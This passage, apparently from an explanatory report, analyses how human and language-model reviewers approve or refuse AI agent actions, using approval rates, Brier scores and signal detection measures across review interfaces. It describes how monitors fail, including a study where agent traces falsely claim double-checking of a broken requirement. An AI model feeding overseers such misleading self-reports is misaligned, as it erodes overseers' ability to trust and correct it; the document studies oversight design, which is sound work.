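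The harmless twin is essential, because a reviewer who refuses everything has an unsafe approval rate of 0%. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the unsafe and legitimate approval rates together. Both rates also matter when assessing Article 14's one numerical requirement, that two people separately verify certain biometric identifications before anyone acts on them. Suppose a company required two approvals for each agent action, and both reviewers had the same approval rates as the ledger's users. If their mistakes were independent, unsafe approvals would fall from 24% to 6%, but legitimate approvals would also fall, from 86% to 74%. In practice, two people who read the same summary will often miss the same fact, so the gain in safety would be smaller.

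A company needs nearly 290 planted violations to measure an unsafe approval rate of about 25% to within five points either way. If one request in 100 is a planted violation, ten reviewers who each answer 50 requests a day would need almost three months to reach that number. Results for one person over a few weeks are far too noisy to use in a performance review.

### Understanding, confidence and missing facts

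A reviewer can refuse a bad request for the wrong reason, such as disliking the file name. To detect this, the tester can lock the reviewer's decision and then ask a question like "What would the auditor have received?" Asking before the decision would tell the reviewer where to look. The tester only needs to ask about a random sample of requests, both planted and real.

Testers can also ask reviewers how sure they are and check whether their confidence is justified. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability of being right and the outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. A reviewer who is 90% sure scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so lower is better.

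Hossain and colleagues report an average Brier score of 0.164 with the chronological log and 0.143 with the ledger, and they describe the ledger's users as better calibrated. But the Brier score also falls when people make fewer mistakes. Log users were right 77.5% of the time and would have scored 0.174 if they had stated 77.5% confidence in every decision. Ledger users were right 80.8% of the time, which gives 0.155 by the same calculation. Higher accuracy alone could therefore account for 0.019 of the observed 0.021 drop. A clearer test of calibration is whether people were right in about 90% of the decisions for which they stated 90% confidence. Studies should also report confidence in wrong approvals separately.

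Testers should also show reviewers wrong and incomplete statements, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. For the request with raw invoice rows, such a test could use four versions.

| What the request states about the attachment | What a careful reviewer would do |
|---|---|
| It contains raw invoice rows | Refuse |
| Nothing | Open the log or refuse |
| Nobody has checked what it contains | Open the log or refuse |
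| It contains summary totals (false) | Open the log and find the conflict |

Each version needs to be paired with one in which the attachment really contains totals. If reviewers approve far more violations when the request states nothing than when it states that nobody has checked, marking gaps is worth the space. If they approve nearly every violation that comes with the false statement, they are trusting the summary completely, and the whole process has the same error rate as the summary.

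### Telling requests apart and being ready to refuse

A pair of approval rates can improve because reviewers recognise violations better or because they refuse more of everything. Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each request causes the reviewer some degree of suspicion, and that violations cause more suspicion on average. It also assumes that the reviewer refuses any request that causes more than a certain level of suspicion.

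Let *H* be the share of violations refused and *F* the share of legitimate requests refused. The function *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) = 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how far apart violations and legitimate requests look to the reviewer. The criterion, *c*, measures how suspicious a request must look before the reviewer refuses it. It is zero when that threshold is halfway between the average suspicion for legitimate requests and the average for violations, and higher when the reviewer needs more suspicion to refuse.

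The ledger's users refused 91 of 120 violations and 17 of 120 legitimate requests, so *H* = 0.758 and *F* = 0.142. The corresponding z-scores are 0.70 and −1.07, which give *d*′ = 1.77 and *c* = 0.19. The table shows the same calculation for the pooled counts for all four interfaces.

| Interface | Violations refused | Legitimate requests refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
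| Exact call | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

With more information, people distinguished violations from legitimate requests better and also refused more readily. On this model, the greater readiness to refuse accounts for roughly two-thirds of the drop in unsafe approvals between the short prompt and the ledger. If people with the short prompt had kept their *d*′ of 1.26 but adopted the criterion of the ledger's users, they would have approved about 33% of violations instead of 55%. They would also have refused 21% of legitimate requests.

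The evidence for that change is also stronger. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in *d*′ from the short prompt to the log would run from about −0.2 to 0.9, which includes no improvement, while the interval for the fall in *c* would run from about 0.1 to 0.7. The interval for the rise in *d*′ from the log to the ledger would run from about −0.4 to 0.7. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, so the decisions were not independent and the true intervals are wider. Pooling people with different thresholds can also distort *d*′. But comprehension rose along with *d*′, which is some reason to think that people were distinguishing the requests better.

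### When violations are rare

Half of the requests in the study were violations. Suppose instead that only one in 1,000 requests is a violation, and that reviewers refuse each kind of request at the same rate as the ledger's users. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are violations, and the reviewers refuse 76 of them. They also refuse about 14,150 of the 99,900 legitimate requests, so only one refusal in 188 is correct.

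The short prompt and the log have the same problem. With either one, about one refusal in 186 would be correct. This is close to the ledger's figure because the ledger's users refused more violations and more legitimate requests, by almost the same proportion. At the ledger's rates, reviewing requests is better than approving them all only if a violation does at least 187 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate request.

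A person who answers 50 requests a day at these rates would wrongly refuse about seven a day and correctly refuse one about every five weeks. Colleagues would complain about the delays, and the reviewer would learn that their suspicions are nearly always wrong. The reviewer would then probably approve more requests and look less closely, as Anthropic's testers may have done late in their sessions. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and suggest varying the share of violations in future studies.

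Reviewers are partly right to approve more readily. If approving a violation does 100 times as much harm as wrongly refusing a legitimate request, a reviewer with the ledger's *d*′ does best by raising *c* from 0.19 to about 1.3. They would then wrongly refuse only 1.4% of legitimate requests, but they would miss 66% of violations even if they never got tired, because the evidence on the screen doesn't separate violations well enough from the many legitimate requests.

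Changing which requests reviewers see can fix this, but telling them to try harder can't. If software settled most of the harmless requests, so that one in 20 of the rest was a violation, more than one refusal in five would be correct at the ledger's rates. Planting violations also helps, as long as reviewers learn afterwards which ones they caught. Adding one for every 100 real requests would make about one refusal in 18 correct, counting the planted ones, which would give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

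### When another model is the reviewer

Companies that replace the human reviewer with a language model need the same paired rates. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against a user's requirements, such as a low price and good service. Half of the recommendations broke one requirement, and in each of those cases the page included a customer review that revealed the problem. The researchers varied the trace, an account of the steps that the recommending model had supposedly taken. For bad recommendations, the longest version said that the model had double-checked the requirement that was broken.

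The overseers caught at least 99% of errors with every version of the account, including the confident one, but longer traces made them reject more correct recommendations. The figures below are for all five models together, when the customer reviews had no labels showing which restaurant they described.

| Trace | Correct recommendations rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
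| Short | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with a claim of double-checking | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers' ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones hardly changed, but they became more inclined to reject. If missed errors and false alarms are equally harmful and half of the recommendations are wrong, the detailed trace increases the total harm by about half. The trace is worth including only if a missed error does at least 15 times as much harm as a false alarm. If one recommendation in 1,000 were wrong, only about one rejection in 600 would be correct.

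In about 60% of the false alarms, the overseer's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about. Labelling each review removed this complaint and cut the odds of a false alarm by about two-thirds. Even with labels, three of the models rejected more correct recommendations as the trace grew, while the other two, both Claude Opus models, barely changed. One of those three rejected 5% without a trace and 30% with the longest one. One model's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one, so its confidence couldn't be used to filter out the mistakes.

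The test used only 19 restaurant tasks, and the evidence of each error was visible. A trace might still mislead an overseer about a hidden error. For requests that a model will review, the results support labelling each fact with the file or recipient it concerns and leaving out the agent's long account of how careful it was.

No people took part, and people may well respond differently. In Microsoft's study of finished work, participants often made the opposite mistake, accepting wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable. The volunteers who tested the ledger refused more readily when they had more to read, but they were reading recorded events, not an agent's claims about its own care. Because a layout that makes a model too suspicious could make a person too trusting, a company that uses both as reviewers should give them the same planted requests and record their rates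 separately.
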